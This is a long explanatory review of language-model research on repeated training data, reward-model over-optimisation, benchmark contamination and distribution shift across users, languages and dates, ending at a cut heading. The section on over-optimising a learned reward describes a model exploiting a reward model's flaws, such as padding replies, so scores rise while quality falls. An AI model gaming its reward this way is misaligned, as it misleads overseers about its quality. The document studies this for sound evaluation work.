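Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text several times was worthwhile, despite earlier advice against it. The best-known part of the result, as summarised by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, is that up to four passes were nearly as good as new text for the models and data in that study, and that the benefit then fell off quickly. The 2023 study described this decline with an extended version of the Chinchilla law, in which further passes can stop helping but can never make the model worse. Kim and colleagues point out that the formula was fitted without most of the runs that had overfitted.

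Kim and colleagues pushed repetition much further, training every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computing power. At the usual twenty tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with 10 million parameters, but their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion. For a 300-million-parameter model, more passes through the text first lowered the loss on held-out text and then raised it, while the loss on the training text kept falling.

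Using a larger model didn't prevent overfitting. The researchers chose the best learning rate and number of passes over the data for each size, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model still did worse than the 600-million one. They note that the largest model's unusual shape may partly explain this, since it has 16 layers and the 600-million one has 24. But when every model made exactly four passes, training loss fell steadily with size while held-out loss still rose, a sign of overfitting. Stronger regularisation also removed the problem without any change to the shape.

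*Regularisation* is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting accidental details. The method here was *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best values in this experiment were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the 300-million one and 3.2 for the two largest, about thirty times the usual setting. With these values, the held-out loss fell at every increase in size and closely followed

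loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions.

The researchers improved on this with *ensembles*. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions. The table gives the resulting losses and the number of equally likely tokens each corresponds to.

| Training method, 200 million tokens | Held-out loss | Equally likely tokens |
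|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 | 43 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 31 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | 26 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 24 |

Only the first loss comes from a trained model. The others are limits that the researchers extrapolated from fitted curves. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that they did train performed as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83% of that ensemble's advantage.

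The best ensembles consisted of models that had each overfitted more than the best single model. They were trained for twice as many passes over the data and, in nearly every case, with half the weight decay. Kim and colleagues suggest that models trained this way learn different features of the text and so complement one another.

### Settings inherited from single-pass training

Some of the damage from repeating data comes from training settings that developers chose for a single pass. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on one billion tokens and varied the *batch size*, the number of text sequences a model processes between updates. Public training recipes for models of this scale use 512 or more. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the largest model's best held-out loss from 3.124 to 2.977, and the loss kept improving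 for 20 passes instead of 8.

Small batches give noisier updates, and Min thinks this noise makes accidental details harder to fit. Late in training, the model with batches of 512 had the lower training loss but the higher held-out loss, which supports that explanation. Batches of 16 were too small, because the many additional updates again lowered the training loss without lowering the held-out loss.

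The order of the text matters too. Kim and colleagues had shown their models identical sequences in the same order on every pass. When Min did this with batches of 512, the best loss was 3.205. Shuffling the sequences lowered it to 3.124, and cutting the documents into new sequences for each pass lowered it to 3.064. The differences were smaller with batches of 64. Two further changes to the parameters that represent the vocabulary lowered the best loss to 2.946 after 32 passes. A model a tenth of the size kept improving for 240 passes.

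With batches of 64, Min also found that a weight decay of 0.3, chosen for the first pass, remained the best value throughout. The very large values in the 2025 experiment therefore probably reflect how little text those models had, and developers who repeat a larger collection may not need them. Small batches slow training, however, because a model has to make its updates one after another. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens would take more than 22 years to train, but offers this figure only as an illustration.

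Another approach is to alter the text slightly on each pass. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens. Without alterations, its held-out loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose for the remaining 84. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, reached after 28 passes. The best combination replaced 5% of the tokens, reversed half of the sequences and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one. Its minimum loss was 3.805, reached after 68 passes.

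Combining alterations can also cancel their benefits. Random replacement at 15% and predicting further ahead each helped alone, but together they gave 3.995, almost as bad as no alteration. Chen and colleagues explain that predicting a distant token requires intact nearby context, which the random tokens destroy.

These results show that the number of safe passes depends on how large the model is relative to its text and on how it is trained. In Min's experiments alone, it ranged from 8 to 240. Repetition can still be a reasonable use of computing power. Stern and colleagues found that, with 100 million tokens of natural text and a fixed computing budget, repeating the text gave a lower held-out loss than spending part of the budget on artificial data such as nested brackets.

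### Small task sets in post-training

Post-training often includes *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The sets of tasks can be tiny compared with pre-training data. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pools of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 prompts, going through each pool 15 times.

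*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run on tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code provably meets its specification. The reward came from that tool. Over about 13 passes, the average reward on held-out tasks rose to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, and later training showed signs of over-optimisation. The held-out reward was also lower on average than the training reward, which is consistent with overfitting to the training tasks. This is one run on one kind of task, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate performance somewhat.

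In this experiment the grader applied fixed rules. When the grader is a trained model, reinforcement learning can fail in a way that training on more tasks does not prevent.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Nobody can write a rule that scores how helpful a reply is, so developers train a *reward model* to do it. The process has the following steps:

1. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.
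2. Developers train the reward model to give higher scores to the replies people chose.
3. The language model writes new replies, and training makes those with high scores more likely.
4. The new replies gradually become different from the ones people compared, so the reward model's scores become less reliable.
5. Any kind of reply that the reward model overrates becomes more common, and at some point the score keeps rising while the replies get worse.

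If the pharmacy's graders tended to prefer longer replies, for example, a reward model might learn to reward length. The assistant's replies would first improve as its explanations became fuller, then get worse as it buried the dose in padding. Training itself would have shifted the distribution of replies that the reward model has to score.

Measuring this overfitting directly would take many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. The gold model supplies comparisons for training a second reward model, which is then used to train the language model. Researchers can then plot the gold score, which stands in for true quality, at every stage.

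They plot it against the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π₀:

D = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))], with replies y drawn from π.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that fits the gold score under reinforcement learning. With d = √D, it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and on how much data it learned from. R is zero at the start, so it measures improvement over the starting model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1). If x = d/d* is the distance as a fraction of the distance at the peak, the constants drop out:

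R(d)/R(d*) = x(1 − log x).

The model gets 85% of the possible improvement at a quarter of the divergence at which improvement peaks. At four times the peak divergence, it keeps 61% of the possible improvement. At about 7.4 times, it performs the same as before training, and beyond that it performs worse. The reward model's own score doesn't show where the peak is.

Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal overfitting to a reward model if that same model grades the responses, because it makes the same mistakes on new prompts. The remedy is to use a different grader, such as a sample of fresh human judgements.

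Larger language models did better overall in the 2022 experiments but showed about the same amount of over-optimisation. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. Over-optimisation also occurred without a separate reward model. The 2024 paper studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and the same formula fitted the results well. Correcting for reply length didn't reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

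### Training on the test task

A test score can also mislead when there has been no over-optimisation and the training data contains no test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer text to pre-training or choosing the training data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

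They compared 56 pre-trained models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of a model's date from that of its computing power C, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the point at which models begin to beat it, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older models. θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

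The researchers then gave all the models the same further training on similar tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics examples, and tested them again. The older models gained much more, and both gaps shrank to half a point.

The advantage might have come from memorised test questions, so the researchers changed only the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The original format takes the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, while the new one lists all the options in the prompt and has the model answer with a letter.

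| Test | Format | Gap at equal computing power (percentage points) | Gap after the same further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | Written answer | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | Most probable continuation | 0.1 | not applicable |
| ARC Challenge | Multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Most probable continuation | 1.2 | not applicable |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

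Newer models did better only in the multiple-choice format, so they had probably learned how to take that kind of test. If they had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats.

The adjustment also changed how the models ranked. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 family beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterward, the three families followed nearly the same curve. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a related effect with an adjustment that needs no separate training data. Model rankings differed between two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, but became much more consistent once each model had adapted to the task.

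A pharmacy choosing a base model to train further should look at the adjusted scores, but one that will use a model exactly as released should look at its unadjusted performance, preferably on real messages. Even if a newer model scores no better after adjustment, it can be cheaper to run. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 closely matches the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took similar computing power to train and costs far more to run. Their main comparison covers benchmarks and models from 2022 to 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about today's models.

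The practice has since become more systematic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and selects the closest for pre-training. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so the method trains models on the test task without using copies of the test examples.

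### Test data that leaks into training

*Leakage*, or contamination, means that the test questions themselves are in the training data, so the model may simply remember the answers.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures the effect of contamination by adding copies of a mathematics test to the pre-training text. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, and results on altered versions of the questions indicated that the models had memorised answers rather than learned to solve the problems. According to the fitted scaling laws, a single copy was enough to bring the loss on the test below the irreducible error of the clean text, which is the lowest loss that any amount of computing power could reach by training on clean text alone. Adding more fresh text diluted the leaked questions and weakened the effect.

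Benchmark leakage in post-training can be just as effective at raising scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Training instead on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, but the contaminated model, with about a ninetieth of the data, scored higher on two of the six benchmarks.

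Developers usually look for leakage by searching the training data for sequences of tokens that also occur in the test. For *HRM-Text* (2026), a model with one billion parameters, researchers sorted test questions by how much of each appeared in the training text and compared the scores. On DROP, a reading test, the model scored significantly higher on leaked questions when they counted matches of 13 tokens, but not when they counted matches of 20. Their rule requires a significant difference in all four of the groups they compare, so it could miss a modest effect. A search for exact matches also can't find reworded or translated questions.

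### One source for training and testing

The repeated-data experiments, like any held-out test, cannot detect a distribution shift. Kim and colleagues, Min, and Chen and colleagues all took their training and held-out text from versions of DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. A lower loss in these experiments means better prediction of other pages from that collection.

There is some evidence that the gains extend beyond web pages. Kim and colleagues chose their training methods before running any benchmarks, and their best ensemble then beat their best model with ordinary weight decay by 9% on average over three question-answering tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the text alterations that gave the lowest loss raised average accuracy on five tests from 41.0% to 42.9%, although a different set of alterations did slightly better. These tests differ from web pages in form, but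 none of them varies who is asking or when, so they don't test whether stronger weight decay or altered text helps under population or temporal shift.

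## Comparisons across groups of users and languages

A language model's users and their requests change within months. In an experiment with small models, a judge nearly always preferred answers from a model trained on a group's own requests to answers from one trained on another group's, although the experiment's design may have inflated this advantage. Anthropic's safety tests of one recent large model found little difference between seven major languages, but the tests did not include several of the languages whose use is growing fastest.

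### Changes in who asks and what they ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations that adults had with ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by subject, so no researcher had to read them. The last column of the table gives each category's density ratio, its share in 2025 divided by its share in 2024.

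| Kind of message | Share in mid-2024 | Share in mid-2025 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to paid work | 53% | 73% | 1.4 |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 1.0 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 1.7 |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% | 0.4 |
| Images and other media | 2% | about 7% | 3.5 |

A test set that matched the mix of messages in mid-2024 would contain less than a third of the media requests needed to match the mix in mid-2025. Looking only at shares can also hide growth in the number of messages. Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total but grew from 213 million to 716 million a day, so a constant rate of unsafe replies to them would have produced more than three times as many unsafe replies.

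In the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, and by June 2025 that share had fallen to 48%. Despite this change in who used ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fall in the share of work messages mainly to existing users, who increasingly used the chatbot for other things. The non-work share among the earliest users closely followed the share among all users. A developer who tracked only new sign-ups would have missed most of this shift toward non-work use.

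More recent figures show the same broadening by language and country. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown by the largest percentages since July 2023. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media requests make up 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or older rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

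These figures come from a company describing its own product, and they leave out business accounts and users under 18. They are good evidence that the distribution of inputs changes, but they don't show whether the model fails more often for the new users or the new tasks.

### Training on one group and answering another

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* tests whether training on some users' requests prepares a model for other users' requests. Its framework, called LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The people had free access to the models in return for letting researchers use their data. The researchers kept 479,000 requests that a classifier had marked as English, together with the first reply to each, and divided them in three ways:

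- *By date*, into twelve periods with equal numbers of requests, which the paper calls months.
- *By user group*, according to how early a person first appeared in the data and how many requests they sent per day. This gave eight groups with enough data.
- *By place*, into nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

The researchers then built 192 settings, each testing a model on a period, group or place it was not specifically trained for. They trained three base models (models that have had only pre-training) on each of 27 training sets, for a total of 81 models. The base models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion.

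In each setting, the paper compared a *mismatched* model, trained on requests from other users or an earlier period, with a *matched* model, which it calls the "oracle". The matched model's training set included data from the period, group or place being tested. Both models answered the same 100 new requests, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer was better or rated them a tie.

The researchers also measured the shift itself by comparing 1,000 training requests with 1,000 test requests in each setting. Their main measure, MAUVE, converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups these lists into clusters, and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two samples. A score near 1 means the samples are very similar, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test request is at least as typical of the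 training requests as a random training request is, and it equals 0.5 when there is no shift. BLEU measures shared words and phrases, and a higher score means more similarity.

The table gives averages over the three base models. The bottom row compares random samples from the whole collection.

| Difference between training and test | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied |
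|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The "73% average loss" reported in the paper's summary is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched models lost, not a 73% fall in quality. Two equally good models that never tied would each lose 50%. A slightly worse answer counts as a full loss, so a model could lose 88% of its comparisons while still giving usable answers.

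The average also combines very different results. Excluding ties, the mismatched model lost about 54% of comparisons when only the date differed, about 98% when the user group differed, and about 99% when the place differed.

Shift and the share of comparisons lost both tended to grow with the time between training and test. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on data from months 0 to 3 lost 53% and won 30% of its comparisons on requests from month 7. Tests on text written after training give more direct evidence about the effect of dates.

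### Unequal conditions behind the loss rates

The loss rate was about twice as high across user groups as across dates, even though user groups differed from one another less than dates did on all three measures in the table. The size of the measured shift therefore does not explain the difference in loss rates.

Part of the explanation is that the matched models in the date comparisons had little training data from the month being tested. To test month 5, the researchers trained the matched model on 10,000 requests sampled from months 0 to 5, and one of the mismatched models on 10,000 from months 0 to 2. About half of the matched model's training data came from the same months as the mismatched model's, and only about a sixth came from month 5. For the test on the last month, that share was only about a twelfth. In the comparisons between user groups or places, all of the matched model's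 data came from the group or place being tested, and none of the mismatched model's did. The 44% and 87% therefore measure different things, and the paper doesn't show that a change of users does twice as much damage as the passage of a few months.

Requests from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average between dates. The model trained on Tokyo's requests still lost 77% of its comparisons on California's requests. That was better than the average for places, as expected with a smaller shift, but far worse than the average for dates.

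The comparisons between user groups and places rule out differences in overall quality as the reason mismatched models did worse nearly everywhere. Each group's model serves as the matched model for that group's requests and as a mismatched model for every other group's, so a model that was simply better than the others would do better in both roles.

Such lopsided results are still surprising for models that started from the same parameters and had only brief further training. It would have helped to have the results missing from the bottom row of the table. The researchers measured the shift between 72 pairs of random samples but did not report how models trained on such pairs fared against each other. They also did not report swapping the order of the two answers, although a judge can favour an answer because of its position. The nearly even results for dates suggest that order was not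 the main cause, provided the researchers arranged the answers the same way throughout.

Individual users may have had a larger effect. The researchers kept test requests out of the training data, but they do not report excluding the people who wrote them. They note that heavy users often sent variations of a single template, and one such template appeared several times in a small sample they read. A matched model may therefore have trained on near-copies of its test requests. The examples printed for individual places suggest something similar, since the two from Massachusetts both ask for a "vividly detailed" story and two of those from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sport. If a few people sent much of the data from each place, the experiment partly measured the differences between those people, which may be much larger than the differences between the populations of two American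 states.

Other conditions varied. Models for places had 5,000 training examples, while the others had 10,000. One of the supposedly English requests from Paris is in French, so the comparisons between places may partly reflect differences in language. The models learned to imitate replies from several OpenAI models. If early and late users received replies from different versions, the matched model would also have learned a different style of answer, which would be partly a concept shift.

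The results are most relevant to a company that trains a small model on its own customers' requests. The models in this experiment had only 5,000 or 10,000 examples from which to learn to follow instructions, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters in a single pass. Similarly, a pharmacy that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a year of messages from one city would probably find that it suited that city's customers better than others. Developers of the largest commercial models use far more varied examples in post-training, so a new user is much more likely to resemble someone in the data. The loss rates from this experiment can't be applied to those models.

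### Harmful replies and wrongful refusals

LENS does not measure safety either. It used a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so its test contains few requests that a model should refuse, and GPT-4o judged how well each answer followed the user's instructions.

Measuring safety for a group of users takes two rates:

- *Harmful-reply rate* = harmful replies ÷ harmful requests.
- *Wrongful-refusal rate* = refusals ÷ harmless requests.

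The harmful-reply rate and the wrongful-refusal rate can each mislead on their own. If a pharmacy's AI assistant refused every message in Polish, including a parent's question about how to store an antibiotic, its harmful-reply rate in Polish would be 0%, but its wrongful-refusal rate would be 100%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a large model released that July, reports low rates of both kinds of failure overall. It also acknowledges that "output quality varies by language", and it describes a difference between groups of users that is unrelated to language. When people use Claude through Anthropic's website, the system prompt includes safety instructions. Developers can connect to the model directly without those instructions, and in Anthropic's tests the model handled harmful requests less well without them. If a larger share of users connected directly, the overall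 rate of harmful replies could therefore rise, as it did when group B grew in the earlier example.

Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and found minimal differences between languages in its responses to harmful requests. Overall, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.06% of harmless ones. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 99.27% and 0.71%.

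This is encouraging evidence for seven widely spoken languages. But the test included only Arabic from the top three non-English languages on ChatGPT, and none of the three whose share grew fastest there. Anthropic's users may speak a different mix of languages from OpenAI's, but the comparison shows that a test can cover billions of speakers and still omit the fastest-growing groups.

The number of test requests per language also matters. If a model gives no harmful replies to n independent harmful requests in some language, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 300 requests, that is 1%. Comparing two languages takes more requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-reply rates of 2% and 4%, a tester needs about 1,100 harmful requests in each language. If a much smaller test finds no significant difference,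 one rate could still be double the other.

Averages over subjects can hide larger differences than averages over languages. Nearly all of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Mythos Preview's overall failure rate was 2.16%, so if that rate is a plain average over requests, this subject made up at most about 9% of the test. On a service where one harmful request in five was about drugs, as could easily happen at a pharmacy, failures on that subject alone would push the overall rate above 5%.

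Dialects need the same kind of test, with harmful and harmless requests in each. Rewriting one set of requests in several dialects keeps the subject constant, so any difference in the results comes from the wording. But the rewritten requests don't represent what speakers of each dialect really ask, so measuring the risk to a real group also requires a sample of that group's own requests. The LENS researchers suspect that different English dialects caused some of the shift they measured between places, but they did not test this separately.

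### Whether scale closes the gap

Researchers disagree about whether larger models and broader training data will solve these problems. Some argue that training on more kinds of text improves a model for everyone because fewer inputs will differ from its training data. Others argue that larger models do better with every group but still do worse with some groups than with others.

The second view draws on a regularity in older benchmarks, which *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) describes in detail. One of Miller's experiments used SQuAD, a test in which models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. Researchers had been comparing models on the same test questions for years, so the leading models might have overfitted to them. The experimenters repeated the original procedure to create a new test from Wikipedia and found no sign of overfitting. When they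 used the procedure on text from three other sources, scores fell sharply across a broad range of models, a drop that the results on the new Wikipedia test had given no reason to expect.

The models' scores on the old and new text followed a nearly straight line. A larger study of more than 100,000 models and 60 distribution shifts, in both image recognition and language, found the same pattern in most cases. It held for models with different architectures, training methods and amounts of training data. If such a line has intercept a and slope b, then

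predicted accuracy on new data = a + b × accuracy on old data.

A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the old data. A positive value means that the model is more accurate on the new data than other models with the same score on the old data.

Suppose the pharmacy tests several assistants in English and Polish, and their scores, in percentage points, lie on the line Polish = 1.5 × English − 60.

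| Assistant | Correct in English | Correct in Polish | Gap in points | Polish error rate ÷ English error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 60% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 90% | 75% | 15 | 2.5 |
| Large | 95% | 82.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 |

All three assistants have an effective robustness of zero, but the large one serves Polish customers much better. A fourth assistant that scored 95% in English and 88% in Polish would have an effective robustness of 5.5 points. It would have learned something that helps specifically with Polish, perhaps from more Polish text.

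This table supports both sides of the dispute. Accuracy in Polish rises with scale and its gap with English shrinks in percentage points, as the first side predicts. But Polish-speaking customers start out twice as likely as English-speaking customers to encounter an error and end up three and a half times as likely. Relative risk deserves particular attention in safety work because a good model's remaining failures are rare and may mostly affect one group.

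Miller concludes that new algorithms or model designs alone are unlikely to remove the drops in accuracy, and suspects that the straight lines come from properties of the benchmarks. This is a reason to doubt that more data of the same kind would help with a shift, but a weaker reason to doubt that broader data would, because broader data can make new kinds of input familiar. The work also dates from 2022, before the current generation of models.

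More recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic's nearly equal results in seven languages support the optimistic view, at least for languages with plenty of text on the web. One result from LENS also supports it. The researchers measured how hard each set of requests was for the trained models to predict, using *perplexity*, which is low when a text is easy to predict. Requests from a different user group were no harder to predict than random samples, and the researchers suggest that this is because the models had already seen so much varied text in pre-training.

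The same models still lost 87% of their comparisons on those requests. Broad pre-training had apparently made the users' language familiar without teaching the models what kind of answer these users would get. Doubling the model's size did not help either. The mismatched Qwen model lost 88% of its comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 89% at 14 billion when the user groups differed, and 88% at both sizes when the places differed.

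This result gives only limited support to the view that gaps persist, because each mismatched model was compared only with a matched model of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter models may well have given every group better answers than the 7-billion-parameter models, whether or not their training data matched, but the researchers did not compare models of different sizes. They also tested only one doubling of size, and the largest commercial models differ from these in post-training as well as size.

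To determine whether scale makes models safer for every group, developers would have to publish rates of harmful replies and wrongful refusals for the same groups over several generations of models, with enough requests from each group to measure rare failures. If both rates fell for every group, scale would have made the models safer for everyone. Developers would still have to check the ratio of rates between groups, which can grow even while every rate falls.

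## Tests on text written after training

Researchers test for temporal shift by training a model on text up to a certain date and measuring its performance on text from progressively later dates. Performance usually declines as the time gap grows, but the rate varies greatly between tasks. Larger models perform better at the start but still lack facts newer than their training data, so the main remedy is to give them current text when they answer.

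### The cost of an old training date

A model may predict articles from December worse than articles from January because it has become more out of date or because the December articles are harder to predict. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) controlled for differences in difficulty in *Mind the Gap* by training two models with 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text and comparing them on the same articles from 2018 and 2019. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019 but not the test articles.

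The older model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, was higher than the up-to-date model's by 6% on one news collection, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection. On all three, the gap widened as the test articles got further from the training text. As in the LENS comparison by date, only part of the up-to-date model's training data, between 6% and 35%, was recent, so the experiment may understate the advantage of fully current data.

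Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, applied the same idea to web pages going back to 2013. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web collections. If L(s, t) is the loss on pages from year t of a model trained on pages from year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

It grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t, and it was larger when the training year came before the test year, as is always the case in deployment. Some of the shift reflects a change in which sites were collected rather than in how people write, because Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more sites in 2017.

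### Words, facts and safe answers

Three changes are mixed together in results like these:

- *New topics and words.* Few news articles before 2018 mentioned "Novichok", the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal that year.
- *Facts that are no longer true.* Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a notice of termination had to do so in a signed letter. Since January 2025, an email has been enough.
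- *Requests whose safe answer has changed.* Suppose the name of a sweet becomes slang for a counterfeit painkiller. A pharmacy's assistant could once answer "Where can I get some?" with the name of a shop, but now it should warn the customer.

New topics are mostly covariate shift, while outdated facts and questions whose safe answer has changed are concept shift. Perplexity is best at detecting new topics and words. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that had become much more common since the training period. The model trained on older text had a perplexity of about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. Its predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and they worsened more on articles about politics and sport than on articles about lifestyle.

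Early work on practical tasks found that performance declined at very different rates as training data became older. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on eight tasks, using data from one period at a time. They kept each test set fixed and varied the age of the training data. They mainly measured F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and mistaken classifications. Over five years, F1 fell by as much as 40 points for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, but by only about one point for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review.

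Performance can decline at different rates even on text from the same source. On tweets, models' performance at sorting names into people, organisations and places fell much more slowly over time than their performance at predicting the author's political party. Part of the difference may be due to label shift, a change in how common each label is. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020.

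### Extrapolating a model into the future

If a model's parameters changed steadily from year to year, a developer could estimate next year's parameters without waiting for next year's data. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested this in *Temporal Generalization* on six tasks. Two tasks, predicting news text and summarising news articles, used language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters. The other four tasks were to classify news headlines by topic, scientific papers by subject, satellite images by land use and school yearbook photographs by gender.

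With θ_t for the latest parameters and θ_{t−1} for those one period earlier, their extrapolation was

estimated future parameters = θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1}).

Setting α to 1 repeats the last period's change in full. The researchers also tried averaging past models and *downscaling*, which multiplies all the latest model's parameters by a number slightly below 1 to try to make the model less overconfident. They chose α and the scaling factor using only past data. The table gives the average accuracy on future periods for the four classification tasks. It includes two established methods: training one model on all past data, and elastic weight consolidation, which discourages large changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data.

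| Method | Headlines | Paper subjects | Satellite images | Yearbook photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 92.6% |
| Downscaling | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 92.6% |
| Average of past models | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% | 87.3% |
| Extrapolation | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% |
| Training on all past data | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% | 92.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 70.1% | 43.2% | 18.0% | 92.8% |

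No method consistently beat the latest model. Training on all past data did slightly better on satellite images, and elastic weight consolidation did slightly better on yearbook photographs, but both leads were about as small as the variation between repeated runs. Downscaling made no difference here because the best scaling factor was 1. On news summaries, it slightly lowered the average perplexity over two future years, from 7.58 to 7.56, while extrapolation raised it to 9.27.

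Even choosing α using future data, which no developer has, did not make extrapolation work. For news summaries, the best α was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so a step back towards the older model would have been better than a step forward. Madaan and colleagues suggest that this is because many different settings of a neural network's parameters give the same predictions, so the change from one model to the next need not follow any trend in the data. Extrapolation worked in an artificial test with a linear model, whose parameters have only one correct setting at each date. But even a perfect account of past trends would not include specific future decisions, such as one next March on the dose of a painkiller.

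### What larger models change

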